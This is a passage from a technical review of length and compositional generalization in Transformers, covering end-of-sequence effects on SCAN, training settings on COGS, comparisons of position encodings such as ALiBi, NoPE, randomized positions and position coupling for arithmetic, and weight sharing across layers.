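| Training without EOS, length oracle | 58 | 54 | 67 | 82 | 88 | 89 | 100 |
| **Csordás and colleagues (all stop on their own)** | | | | | | | |
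| Absolute, separate layers | 0 | 4 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| Absolute, shared layers | 2 | 5 | 14 | 21 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| Relative, separate layers | 20 | 12 | 31 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative, shared layers | 20 | 12 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Blocking the end-of-sequence (EOS) token raised the usual Transformer's accuracy from 0 to 53% at cutoff 22 and from 0 to 76% at cutoff 26. The model had learned much of the correct output but stopped too soon. Leaving EOS out of training added only five or six more points at these cutoffs. For LSTMs at cutoff 22, blocking EOS raised accuracy only from 16% to 18%, while training without it raised accuracy to 61%.

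Newman and colleagues argue that training with EOS makes a network track its position in the output in a way that fails beyond the training lengths. Their evidence comes from the internal vectors of LSTMs. For Transformers, the scores suggest that the problem is mainly deciding when to stop. The effect was also weak in German-to-English translation. With the length oracle, Transformers trained without EOS scored at most 1.3 BLEU higher than those trained with it, and slightly lower on one of three splits. The researchers suspect that natural sentences contain other cues to length.

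The oracle also reveals part of the answer in SCAN. To carry out "run around right thrice", a model has to output the same eight actions three times. When the oracle ends the output at the right place, the model can keep repeating those actions without counting to three. Oracle scores therefore overstate how much of the task a model has learned.

Relative positions solved most of the end-of-sequence (EOS) problem without an oracle. Accuracy was at most 36% with absolute positions, but reached 100% at every cutoff from 26 up with relative positions and shared layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that absolute position encodings are the main cause of the EOS problem in Transformers. A model with absolute encodings can easily learn a rule such as "stop by position 26", which fits all the training data. Relative encodings make that rule harder to learn, so the model is more likely to learn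 to stop based on how much of the command remains.

At cutoff 22, however, relative positions brought accuracy to only 20%, close to the 19.6% that the Google group got with different code. About the same share of test commands don't contain the phrase missing from training, so a model that could handle the extra length but not the new phrase would score about 20%. Neither group reports accuracy by phrase, though, so the match only suggests that this is what happened.

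### Positions and sharing in all four combinations

Csordás and colleagues tested the same four designs on other tasks and got these mean accuracies, in percent. The place-value questions come from a dataset of school mathematics.

| Task | Absolute, separate | Absolute, shared | Relative, separate | Relative, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, longer outputs | 57 | 77 | 64 | 81 |
| CFQ, new combinations (MCD) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
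| PCFG productivity | 65 | 78 | unstable | 85 |
| PCFG systematicity | 87 | 93 | 89 | 96 |
| COGS | 80 | 78 | 81 | 77 |
| Place value | 12 | 20 | unstable | 75 |

Testing all four combinations of position encoding and layer sharing showed that the effect of sharing can depend on the position encoding. On SCAN at cutoff 26, sharing lowered median accuracy from 29% to 21% with absolute positions but raised it from 61% to 100% with relative ones. Sharing also made training more stable. On PCFG productivity and place value, models with relative positions but without sharing sometimes dropped to zero accuracy during training and never recovered.

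The comparison is clearest on PCFG, where all models had six layers per stack and vectors of the same length. The model with shared weights had about 8 million parameters and did better than the model with separate weights, which had about 45 million. On CFQ, the models with shared weights had six layers per stack instead of two, and vectors twice as long, so the gain from 57% to 77% on longer outputs could come from depth or width as well as from sharing.

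Both groups found that sharing helps on PCFG and slightly hurts on COGS, but their scores differ widely. Csordás and colleagues reached 85% and 96% on PCFG, compared with 63.4% and 82.8% for the Google models, which were much smaller and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of about 237. Longer training alone raised the score of a standard Transformer with absolute positions to 65% on the productivity split, from the 50% that Hupkes and colleagues had reported after 25 passes.

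### How training settings changed COGS

Kim and Linzen reported 35% accuracy on the COGS generalization set. They used early stopping, testing the model on ordinary validation examples every 500 training steps and ending training after five checks without improvement. On COGS, a model gets nearly all of these examples right early on, so training ends while accuracy on new combinations may still be rising.

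When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. In some of their own runs, early stopping would have selected a model with less than half the accuracy on the generalization set that the run eventually reached. The original setup was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing it from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

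Further changes brought the score to 81%. They fixed the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and removed label smoothing, a technique that trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident. They also changed the scale of the vectors that enter the first layer, and compared three ways to set the initial sizes of the word and position vectors:

| Scaling | COGS generalization | PCFG productivity |
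|---|---|---|
| Multiply small word vectors by √d, as in the original Transformer | 78% ± 3 | 47% ± 27 |
| No scaling, larger initial word vectors | 62% ± 6 | 63% ± 2 |
| Small word vectors, position vectors divided by √d | 80% ± 0 | 65% ± 3 |

By the group's definitions, the last two schemes start with the same balance between word and position and differ only in overall size, by a factor of √d (about 23 for vectors of 512 numbers). This difference changed COGS accuracy by 18 points, while all three schemes scored 100% on ordinary validation examples.

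Even a validation set made of new combinations would help with such choices only if researchers judged models by accuracy rather than loss. On COGS and one CFQ split, the average loss on the generalization set rose during training even as accuracy improved, so stopping at the lowest loss would again have ended training too early. For CFQ, Csordás and colleagues traced this to examples the model never got right, because the loss on them grew faster than it fell on the others.

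COGS accuracy rose from 35% to 80% without a new architecture, and relative positions added only one more point. This casts doubt on what the Google group's COGS scores measure. Their models made 16 passes through the training set, whereas 50,000 steps of 128 examples each is about 265 passes. The copy decoder's gain from 17.7% to 52.0% may partly reflect faster learning, since a plain decoder reached 80% with a larger model and more training.

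### Was the decoder at fault?

Ontañón and colleagues got their best COGS result, 78.4%, from sequence tagging, using an encoder with five prediction heads and no decoder. None of their encoder-decoder models averaged more than 52.0%. They suggest that the encoder can parse the sentence correctly but that the decoder may be unable to generate the right output from that parse. However, Csordás and colleagues reached 81% with an ordinary decoder, which seems to refute this.

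However, the averages hide a major difference between types of COGS test sentence. Of the 21 types, 18 put known words into known structures, and only three require new structures. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) lists results for these types separately. The table compares these results with those of two taggers from the Google group, in percent.

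| Type of test sentence | Ordinary decoder, 81% overall | Tagger with absolute positions | Best tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known structures (mean of 18 types) | 95 | 74 | 85 |
| Phrase modifies the subject, in training only the object | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| More deeply nested prepositional phrases | 0 | 14 | 68 |
| More deeply nested clauses | 0 | 0 | 23 |

With the right training settings, the ordinary decoder handled known structures well enough. It did better on them than the best tagger, which failed almost completely on verbs it had seen only on their own, because the tags for a single verb don't encode which relations the verb allows. On new structures, the tagger got some examples right and the ordinary decoder got none. A model can score up to 86% on COGS without getting any new structures right.

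Tagging changes more than the decoder, though. The training labels state each word's parent, so the model learns sentence structure directly from them. A fixed program writes the formula, and the number of labels is always correct. The two taggers also differ in position encoding, weight sharing and how they predict the parent, so it is unclear from their scores which of these produced the gain on new structures. Some remaining errors are unrelated to output format. When a phrase modified the subject, the best tagger often found the whole structure but labeled the subject "theme" instead of "agent", matching the training examples in which such a phrase modified an object.

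Yao and Koller tested the role of the decoder more directly with BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model. They kept its encoder fixed and trained a small classifier to predict the relation between two words from the encoder's vectors for them. When the classifier's training data included examples of the new structures, it got 82 to 92% of sentences right on the three structural types. With random vectors in place of the encoder's, it got 0 to 65% right. BART's vectors therefore contain the information needed to analyze these sentences.

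The classifier scored 0, 5 and 27% when its training data came only from the original COGS training set. It failed to generalize to new structures even though it didn't have to generate a sequence or decide when to stop. Giving BART the correct syntax tree as input didn't solve the problem either, and it scored 0, 5 and 8%. The ordinary decoder is one obstacle, but a model without it can also learn a rule that works only for the structures in its training data.

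Models with more built-in structure do much better. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports overall scores above 98% for two parsers that combine word meanings along a predicted tree, although one of them needed additional training examples. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) describes a tagging model that outperforms all other treeless models by a wide margin. Part of the difficulty comes from the notation of the COGS formulas. *ReCOGS* (2023) introduced a revised version, in which ordinary Transformers have reached low but nonzero scores on new structures. It also adopted a fixed number of training passes because of the earlier findings on early stopping.

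### How far to trust the comparisons

Ontañón and colleagues added their design choices in sequence. Seven position encodings, two decoders, six sizes and weight sharing on or off give 168 possible encoder-decoder models, of which they report 21. They tested sharing only in models that already had relative positions and a copy decoder, so their results don't show how sharing affects models without those features. They ran the size and sharing experiments on variants of the model with the best average so far on the test sets, which favors designs that happened to do well on these particular tests.

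Each task was run only three to ten times, and results on some tasks varied greatly between runs. At the 40.3% stage, duplication averaged 28.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a best run of 68.3%. On set intersection, runs tended to end at either chance level or 100%. The gain on addition is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of one or two points in the 12-task mean is not informative.

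The group used the default learning rate for every size, which put some designs at a disadvantage. Without sharing, the duplication score fell from 57.2% with four small layers per stack to 0 with six. In further runs, a lower learning rate prevented this collapse in the larger models, so the drop is not good evidence against depth. The group also failed at first to reproduce their results in a different software library. They recovered some results only when they matched the original code's initial parameter values and normalized the vectors after each attention or feed-forward step instead of before it. The scores therefore depend on initialization, normalization and training schedule as well as architecture.

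Later experiments support the advantage of relative positions but show less benefit from depth and weight sharing. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) trained encoder-decoder models on SCAN's length split with relative or absolute positions in the encoder, with and without weight sharing, and with up to 256 layers per stack. Accuracy was between 4% and 11% in every configuration, and more layers didn't help. In the Google study, shared models had improved from about 2% with two small layers per stack to 19% with six. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but one possibility is the decoder's position encoding, which the later experiment didn't vary and which matters most for the EOS decision.

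The same researchers tested parity with encoders of eight and 40 layers, trained on strings of up to 20 digits. On longer strings, models with relative positions got 54 to 65% right, while those with absolute positions got 49 to 52%, which is roughly chance. The advantage came entirely from long strings that contained no more ones than some training string. With more than 20 ones, every design was at chance, with or without weight sharing. Average accuracy on longer inputs can therefore suggest length generalization even when the model has only memorized the answers for familiar counts of ones.

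Extra depth didn't help with the new structures in COGS either. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites experiments by Petty and colleagues in which models with up to 32 layers stayed near 0% accuracy. Limited capacity doesn't explain such failures in general. For SCAN, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues wrote a program that solves every command and converted it into the parameters of a Transformer with shared layers, which needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples. Ordinary training never found a comparable solution. Models with only two layers fit the training set, and the researchers suspect that training favors solutions that need few layers, even when many more are available.

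## Experiments on position encodings and longer inputs

Ontañón's and Csordás's groups didn't test decoder-only models or newer encodings such as RoPE. Later experiments change only the network's position encoding, and their results differ on which general-purpose encoding handles longer inputs best. The largest gains come instead from choosing the position numbers to suit the task.

### ALiBi and perplexity

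Press and colleagues tested ALiBi on language modeling, the task of predicting the next token of ordinary text. They measured perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_t)

Here p_t is the probability that the model gave to the t-th of N tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

On Wikipedia text, an ALiBi model trained on sequences of 512 tokens had a perplexity of 19.73 at that length and 18.40 on sequences of 3,072 tokens. A sinusoidal model trained on sequences of 3,072 tokens did worse, with 18.67. The result held for models with 1.3 billion parameters, where an ALiBi model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested on 2,048 got 8.92. A sinusoidal model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens for the same amount of time got 9.01, and one trained on 1,024 got 48.85. Researchers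 could therefore train on short sequences, which takes less compute, and use the model on long ones.

However, lower perplexity on longer sequences doesn't mean the model uses the additional text. The usual evaluation cuts a text into separate segments, and the first tokens of each segment have little context. With segments of 1,000 tokens, 10% of predictions have at most 100 tokens of context, compared with only 5% for segments of 2,000. Perplexity can therefore fall even if the model ignores everything more than 512 tokens back.

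Press and colleagues checked this by moving the segment forward one token at a time, which gives every prediction the full context. The table compares models trained on 512-token inputs.

| Encoding and evaluation | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi, separate segments | 19.73 | 18.81 | 18.50 | 18.48 | 18.40 |
| ALiBi, full context | 17.98 | 17.92 | 18.20 | 18.28 | 18.30 |
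| T5 bias, full context | 17.92 | 18.51 | 20.36 | 22.62 | 30.77 |
| Sinusoidal, full context | 18.35 | 204.42 | 264.74 | 306.19 | 360.12 |

With full context, ALiBi's improvement disappears. The distant text contains useful information, since an ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens reached a perplexity of 16.96 in the same test. Press and colleagues conclude that their models might not use any context beyond the training length.

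ALiBi's distance penalty explains this well. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) treats ALiBi as windowed attention, in which each token can attend only to recent tokens. The attention maps in *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* (2025) indicate that window size varies by head, with smaller penalty slopes giving larger windows. Unfamiliar distances have little effect on a model that mostly ignores distant tokens. This is enough for good perplexity if most words can be predicted from nearby text, but it doesn't help a model copy a digit from 40 places back.

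### Ten tasks and five encodings

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared encodings on tasks with exact answers. They tested sinusoidal positions, the T5 bias, ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE in decoder-only models with 12 layers and about 107 million parameters. They trained three models from scratch for each task and encoding, changing only the random seed, and used the same settings for every encoding.

Eight of the ten tasks were copying, reversal, addition, sorting, parity, summation modulo 10, evaluating polynomials, and following chains of assignments such as "a = −1; b = −a". The researchers trained on lengths up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40, measured in digits, terms or words depending on the task. They used the existing length splits for the other two tasks, SCAN and PCFG.

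At the lengths used in training, nearly all models were close to perfect. At longer lengths, NoPE had the best average rank across the tasks, with the T5 bias close behind. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and RoPE and sinusoidal encodings ranked last. Although RoPE is a relative encoding, its results resembled those of absolute position encodings more than those of the T5 bias.

Average rank shows how often one encoding beats another but not by how much, and an encoding can rank first on a task that every model fails. The ranking is good evidence that a decoder can work without explicit position encodings, but it doesn't show that NoPE solves the problem of longer inputs.

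Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof that NoPE can imitate a relative encoding shows how this could work. Once the first layer has turned its average of 1/t at position t into t itself, a head in a later layer can build the query at position t and the key at position i so that they begin with

q_t = (1, −t, …)
k_i = (i, 1, …)

These entries contribute 1·i + (−t)·1 = −(t − i) to the dot product, and the remaining entries compare contents. The contribution is −3 for positions 10 and 7, and also for positions 40 and 37. This head has a linear distance penalty, like ALiBi. If the first layer produces some other function of t, later heads can implement other penalties.

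The step from 1/t to t limits what the theorems imply about longer inputs. Since 1/t always lies between 0 and 1, a feed-forward network with fixed parameters can output only a bounded range of values, while t has no upper limit. For any given maximum length, some parameters recover the position, but no single setting does so at every length.

To find out what attention patterns training produces, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the same SCAN examples to models with different position encodings and compared their attention weights. They measured the difference between two heads by averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, over all query positions. The distance between two models at a given layer was the smallest difference between any head of one and any head of the other. By this measure, NoPE was closest to the T5 bias and furthest from RoPE and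 sinusoidal positions.

The researchers take this as a sign that NoPE models learn relative positions in practice. But the measure is lenient, because two layers count as similar even if only one pair of their heads is similar.

They also tested whether the choice of encoding still matters when the model uses a scratchpad, meaning that it writes intermediate steps before its answer. For 53726 + 1917, the first step adds 6, 7 and the carry, writes down 3, updates the carry to 1 and repeats the remaining digits. They trained on lengths of up to 8, because scratchpads make sequences very long, and tried several formats that left out different parts of each step. The scratchpad helped only on addition, where it helped with every encoding, but the choice of encoding still mattered. In the addition models, attention heads with NoPE and the T5 bias attended both to nearby tokens and to distant ones,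 such as the original numbers. ALiBi heads attended mostly to nearby tokens, and heads with RoPE and sinusoidal positions spread their attention more evenly.

Finally, the group trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on computer code, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. On files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens, their perplexities with 1,024 tokens of context were 2.19 for NoPE, 2.23 for ALiBi and 2.15 for RoPE. With 1,400 tokens of context, they were 2.12, 2.31 and 252. When the researchers trained the models further on some of the small tasks, all three did equally well, because the task inputs were much shorter than the pretraining sequences. Differences between encodings may therefore not appear until inputs exceed the pretraining sequence length.

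### A new distance at a familiar length

When a model trained to copy at most 16 digits is tested on 17, it has to handle new position numbers and connect tokens across a new distance. If it fails, we can't tell from the score which change caused the failure. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated these changes by keeping the sequence length fixed.

The sequences always have 256 tokens, most of them random numbers. A control token marks the ten numbers before it, and when the control token appears again, the model has to output those numbers. The delay between the two control tokens is 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in the tests. In a second task, the model has to copy only the even numbers among the ten. Each token is scored separately, and the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so one mistake doesn't cause others.

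Training covered all 256 positions, and the model computed attention scores between tokens 60 places apart in every sequence. A delay of 60 is therefore new only in that the model never had to copy anything over that distance during training.

All three encodings that Nevermann and Gros tested worked well at the trained delays. Outside this range, NoPE did best on both tasks, followed by ALiBi and then RoPE. Every rotation angle in the test had occurred in training, so unfamiliar angles can't be the whole explanation for RoPE's weakness.

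Nevermann and Gros don't identify the mechanism. One possibility is that RoPE makes it easy for a head to favor a particular distance. When all training delays are between 15 and 25, heads that attend roughly that far back reduce the training loss, but they attend to the wrong place when the delay is 60. A NoPE head has no direct way to favor a distance, so it may rely more on the control tokens. ALiBi can't single out a distance of 20, but it penalizes a distance of 60 more heavily than a distance of 20.

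Another experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Nevermann and Gros trained models on both tasks at once, with delays of 15 to 25 for ordinary copying and 45 to 55 for selective copying. With NoPE and ALiBi, ordinary copying improved at delays of around 45 to 55, so the models transferred some of what they had learned from one task to the other. The transfer also made ordinary copying worse within its own training range. RoPE models showed little transfer but avoided this damage, as expected if they had learned each task for its own range of distances.

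The researchers report the best of five runs for each encoding, although the runs differed little. NoPE's advantage depends on vector length. In models with shorter vectors, NoPE had trouble learning to copy even at the trained delays, while RoPE and ALiBi were much more stable. Training on a wider range of delays improved accuracy beyond that range, but as the maximum delay rose from 5 to 50, accuracy improved more slowly than the range grew.

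### Random position numbers

If unfamiliar positions are part of the problem, one solution is to train on short inputs with large position numbers. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) draw random position numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sort them. A five-token string might get the positions 83, 412, 977, 1305 and 1960. A 500-token string gets its positions from the same range, so none of them is new. The method works with any encoding that uses position numbers, including RoPE.

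The drawback is that exact distances lose their meaning. Two neighboring tokens may be 3 apart in one training step and 600 apart in another, so the model can rely only on their order. Ruoss and colleagues found that sorting the position numbers was necessary.

They trained encoder-only models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on every length from 41 to 500. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six of the tasks.

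| Task | Relative | Relative, randomized | RoPE | RoPE, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a repeated string | 54.0 | 100.0 | 56.5 | 88.7 |
| Reversal | 58.3 | 95.1 | 51.9 | 69.9 |
| Duplication | 51.7 | 75.1 | 50.9 | 68.9 |
| Binary addition | 54.3 | 64.5 | 50.4 | 60.2 |
| Binary multiplication | 52.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Parity | 51.8 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 52.3 |

Random guessing scores 50% on all six tasks, even those with long outputs, so accuracy is measured per symbol. At 75% accuracy on duplication, halfway between guessing and perfect copying, very few long outputs would be entirely correct. Each number is the best of 30 runs, from ten seeds at each of three learning rates.

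Random positions nearly solved reversal but had almost no effect on parity or multiplication, so unfamiliar position numbers are only one of several causes of failure. Ruoss and colleagues mention another, the dilution of attention in longer sequences. The method also requires knowing the maximum length in advance, because a range much larger than necessary would leave many position numbers untrained. Where it works, the method saves a lot of computation. On the missing-symbol task, it reached 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than ordinary training on strings of up to 500 symbols.

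Other researchers have used variants of this idea. *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* describes causal models that replaced positions with labels arbitrarily paired with the items, and generalized well to longer sequences on copying and sorting. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw positions from a continuous range instead of whole numbers. They report gains on length generalization and commonsense reasoning tests, so random positions seem to be useful for more than artificial strings.

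### How much addition depends on chance

Zhou and colleagues trained models on addition using random positions and FIRE. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first and added index hints, which are letters that mark matching digits. Before reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 with hints becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Their best model, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy.

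Reversing the digits helps because a decoder writes from left to right, while carries move from right to left. If the decoder writes the last digit first, each digit depends only on two input digits and the previous step.

Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, but with different initial parameters. All ten reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy at familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers ranged from near zero to near perfect. They then combined three sets of initial parameters with five data orders. Changing the order alone could make a large difference, although some initial parameters gave good results with almost any order. Accuracy on long numbers also fluctuated during training.

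Stronger regularization, which discourages large or overly specialized parameters, reduced this variation only slightly. Larger models didn't help reliably either. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit numbers, outperforming a model with 268 million.

This kind of variation makes comparisons between encodings harder to trust. Zhou and colleagues ranked FIRE well above NoPE, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues found in 2023 that NoPE does better than explicit encodings. Both results can be correct, because the 2023 comparison didn't include FIRE. Zhou and colleagues tested only addition, mostly with index hints, and reported the best of ten runs for each encoding, which shows how well a model can do with that encoding rather than how well it usually does. Random positions greatly improved FIRE but made KERPLE worse.

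When Zhou and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to ten digits and tested them on 11-digit numbers, the models often summed digits next to the correct ones. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry. This suggests that the models could add digits but couldn't reliably find the right ones.

### Matching digits with the same position

In 2024, two groups independently solved this problem by giving digits with the same place value the same position number. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, use the example 653 + 49 = 702. They pad the numbers with zeros and reverse the answer, so the model reads 653 + 049 = and has to write 2070. The position numbers start at a random value, which is 6 in this example.

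| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the model has written 2 and 0 and must next write the hundreds digit, 7. This depends on the hundreds digits of the two inputs, 6 and 0. With ordinary positions, these are nine and five places back from the last token written. For 200-digit numbers, the hundreds digits would be 206 and five places back, and when the model reached the leading digits, those would be 600 and 399 places back. The model would have to compute these distances from the length of the numbers and the digit it has reached.

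With coupled positions, the token the model has just written is at position 7 and both hundreds digits are at position 6. For every digit of every sum, the digits to add are one position below the current token, so the model can find them by looking up that position.

The model also works out the carry from a lookup. The three tokens at position 7 are the tens digits 5 and 4 and the 0 that the model has just written in the answer. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the answer has a 0, the tens must have added up to 10, including a carry from the units. The model therefore has to carry 1, which makes the hundreds digit 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.

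Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with two attention heads can carry out this procedure for numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the token vectors. With d = 57, the limit is more than a million digits. In a trained model with one layer and two heads, one head attended to the digits for the sum and the other to those for the carry, much as in the proof.

A one-layer NoPE model can't do this, because the first digit of its answer doesn't depend on the order of the earlier input tokens. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit additions and 0.13% of five-digit additions right.

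Coupled positions are learned absolute positions, so the random starting point is needed to train the vectors for large position numbers. The largest trained position still limits input length.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduce Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They write all numbers in reverse and count digits from the start of each number, so units get the first position, tens the second and so on, without padding. In training, the count starts at a random number between 1 and 100, so problems of up to 20 digits can use positions up to about 120. The models still worked on problems of roughly that length.

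A second paper by Cho, Cha and colleagues, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), extends coupling to sums of many numbers. The model keeps a running total in a scratchpad, so for 57 + 48 + 96 it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. Each token has two position numbers. One identifies the digit's place within its number, and the other matches each input number with a step of the running total. At each step the model adds only two numbers, however many there are in the problem.

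For each method, the table compares the longest training inputs with the longest inputs on which the method reached the stated accuracy. An answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right.

| Method | Task | Training | Test | Accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, random positions and index hints (Zhou and colleagues) | Addition | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
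| Abacus (McLeish and colleagues) | Addition | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% | mean of 3 |
| Coupling (Cho and colleagues) | Addition | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |
| Coupling with scratchpad (Cho and colleagues) | Sum of many numbers | 10 numbers, 10 digits each | 30 numbers, 30 digits each | at least 90% | median |
| Coupling with scratchpad (Cho and colleagues) | Multiplication | 10 by 10 digits | 20 by 15 digits | at least 78% | median |

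Models trained with Coupling or Abacus generalized to longer numbers than models trained with index hints, and did so in typical runs, not only the best ones. In Cho and colleagues' own comparison, models trained with index hints on 30 digits did not generalize past 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more. These results suggest that much of the variation in earlier addition experiments came from whether the model happened to learn to align the digits.

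Training length still mattered. Coupled models trained on 10 digits worked on up to 70, and those trained on 20 worked on up to 135. Adding layers didn't help, and six-layer models did slightly worse than those with one to five. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper models more easily learn shortcuts that work only at lengths seen in training.

### Positions computed from content

Coupling requires a person to write a numbering rule for each task. Abacus embeddings need only a simple rule based on the tokens themselves, since the count restarts with every number. A network can also learn what to count. In Contextual Position Encoding (CoPE), which Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, the distance from token i back to token j is

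p_ij = Σ g_ik, summed over k from j to i

Each gate g_ik is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the query at i and the key at k. If every gate is 1, the sum counts tokens. If the gates are 1 at plus signs and 0 elsewhere, the sum counts how many numbers back a digit is, so the position doesn't grow when the numbers get longer.

The gates have to be nearly exact for this to work on long inputs. A gate of 0.01 where it should be 0 adds only 0.2 over 20 tokens but 10 over 1,000. The model still needs a trained vector for each count, so a sum of 30 numbers could cause the same problem as an unfamiliar position.

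### Do the positions supply part of the answer?

The person who couples positions already knows which digits belong together, and a program applies that knowledge correctly to 200-digit numbers. The network's remaining task hardly changes with length. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and additions of up to 30 digits cover all of them many times. The hard part of generalizing to longer numbers therefore arguably happens outside the network, much as a fixed program wrote the formulas for the COGS taggers.

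Cho and colleagues accept much of this. They describe coupling as a way to give a Transformer the known structure of a task, and leave discovering unknown structure to future work. But their experiments show that the network has to learn more than the 200 cases. Index hints provide the same alignment in the text, yet models with hints failed at much shorter lengths. In multiplication by a two-digit number, a digit in the middle of the answer depends on several input digits, but coupling links it to at most two. Models with two or more layers still generalized to longer numbers than those in training, although models with one layer couldn't learn the task.

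Random positions hardly improved performance on parity. Cho and colleagues' second paper adds a scratchpad that records whether the number of ones so far is odd, and coupling matches each entry with its input digit. Without the scratchpad, models with NoPE, RoPE and FIRE fell to chance just beyond the training lengths. With it, NoPE and FIRE did well up to 35 digits, and coupling was nearly perfect up to 100. Each step with the scratchpad only requires combining two known bits, but models with NoPE and FIRE still had to find those bits in longer strings.

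The results are strong evidence that models fail on long additions mainly because they have trouble aligning digits, since they do well when the alignment is provided. This is much weaker evidence that a Transformer would learn the alignment on its own. Every encoding builds in some assumption, but a rule for pairing digits applies to far fewer tasks than the assumption that distance matters more than absolute position.

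In a sorting experiment by McLeish and colleagues, Abacus embeddings generalized better than FIRE to longer numbers but worse to longer lists. The models were trained to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. When the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits, accuracy was 69% with Abacus and 55% with FIRE. When the lists instead grew to as many as 30 numbers, accuracy was 10% with Abacus and 21% with FIRE. Abacus positions identify a digit's place within a number but not the number's place in the list. Using both encodings together gave 67% on longer numbers and 21% on longer lists, close to the better result in each case.

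Abacus embeddings also improved addition in models with RoPE, so a language model could in principle use them for numbers and another encoding for everything else. McLeish and colleagues didn't test this on natural language, where numbers start with their most significant digit. Because Abacus embeddings count from the start of each number, they would give the 6 in 653 and the 4 in 49 the same position, although the 6 stands for hundreds and the 4 for tens.

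## Experiments on sharing weights across layers

Position encodings help a network find the right tokens in a longer input, but some problems also need more computation steps than any training problem. A network with separate layers can take only as many steps as it has layers. Researchers have claimed three benefits for running the same layers repeatedly: it uses fewer parameters, it helps a network recombine operations it already knows, and it allows extra loops at test time, which might solve problems that need more steps than those in training. These claims need separate evidence, because a network can use fewer parameters without generalizing better, and it can recombine known operations without benefiting from extra loops.

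### The Universal Transformer

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, applied the same block repeatedly to every token. Ordinary Transformers failed at tasks such as copying strings longer than those in training, so they wanted to add older recurrent networks' bias toward learning repeated operations. The block receives a sinusoidal signal for the number of the current pass, so it can behave differently each time. After each pass, an optional halting mechanism selects which tokens to keep updating, and the vectors of halted tokens stay the same.

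"Universal Transformers" tested its model on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. With joint training on all tasks, the average error fell from 22.1% for a standard Transformer to 0.47% with shared layers, and to 0.29% with halting, which lets the model choose how many passes to make for each token. The halting model used an average of 2.3 passes per token when a question depended on one fact from the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. It had learned to use more computation on harder questions, but the experiment did not test it on questions harder than those in training.

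### Parameters, computation and depth

Whether weight sharing helps can depend on the baseline. In 2025, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary models of the same depth or the same size on artificial tasks such as addition and multi-step lookups. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes their finding that k layers looped L times nearly match kL separate layers and do significantly better than k layers that run once. Sharing thus removes most of the parameters at a given depth with a small loss of accuracy. The looped model does better than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but it uses L times as much computation. A 2021 result on PCFG was more favorable to sharing, since a model with shared layers outperformed one of the same depth that had separate layers and more than five times as many parameters.

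### Why sharing alone was not enough

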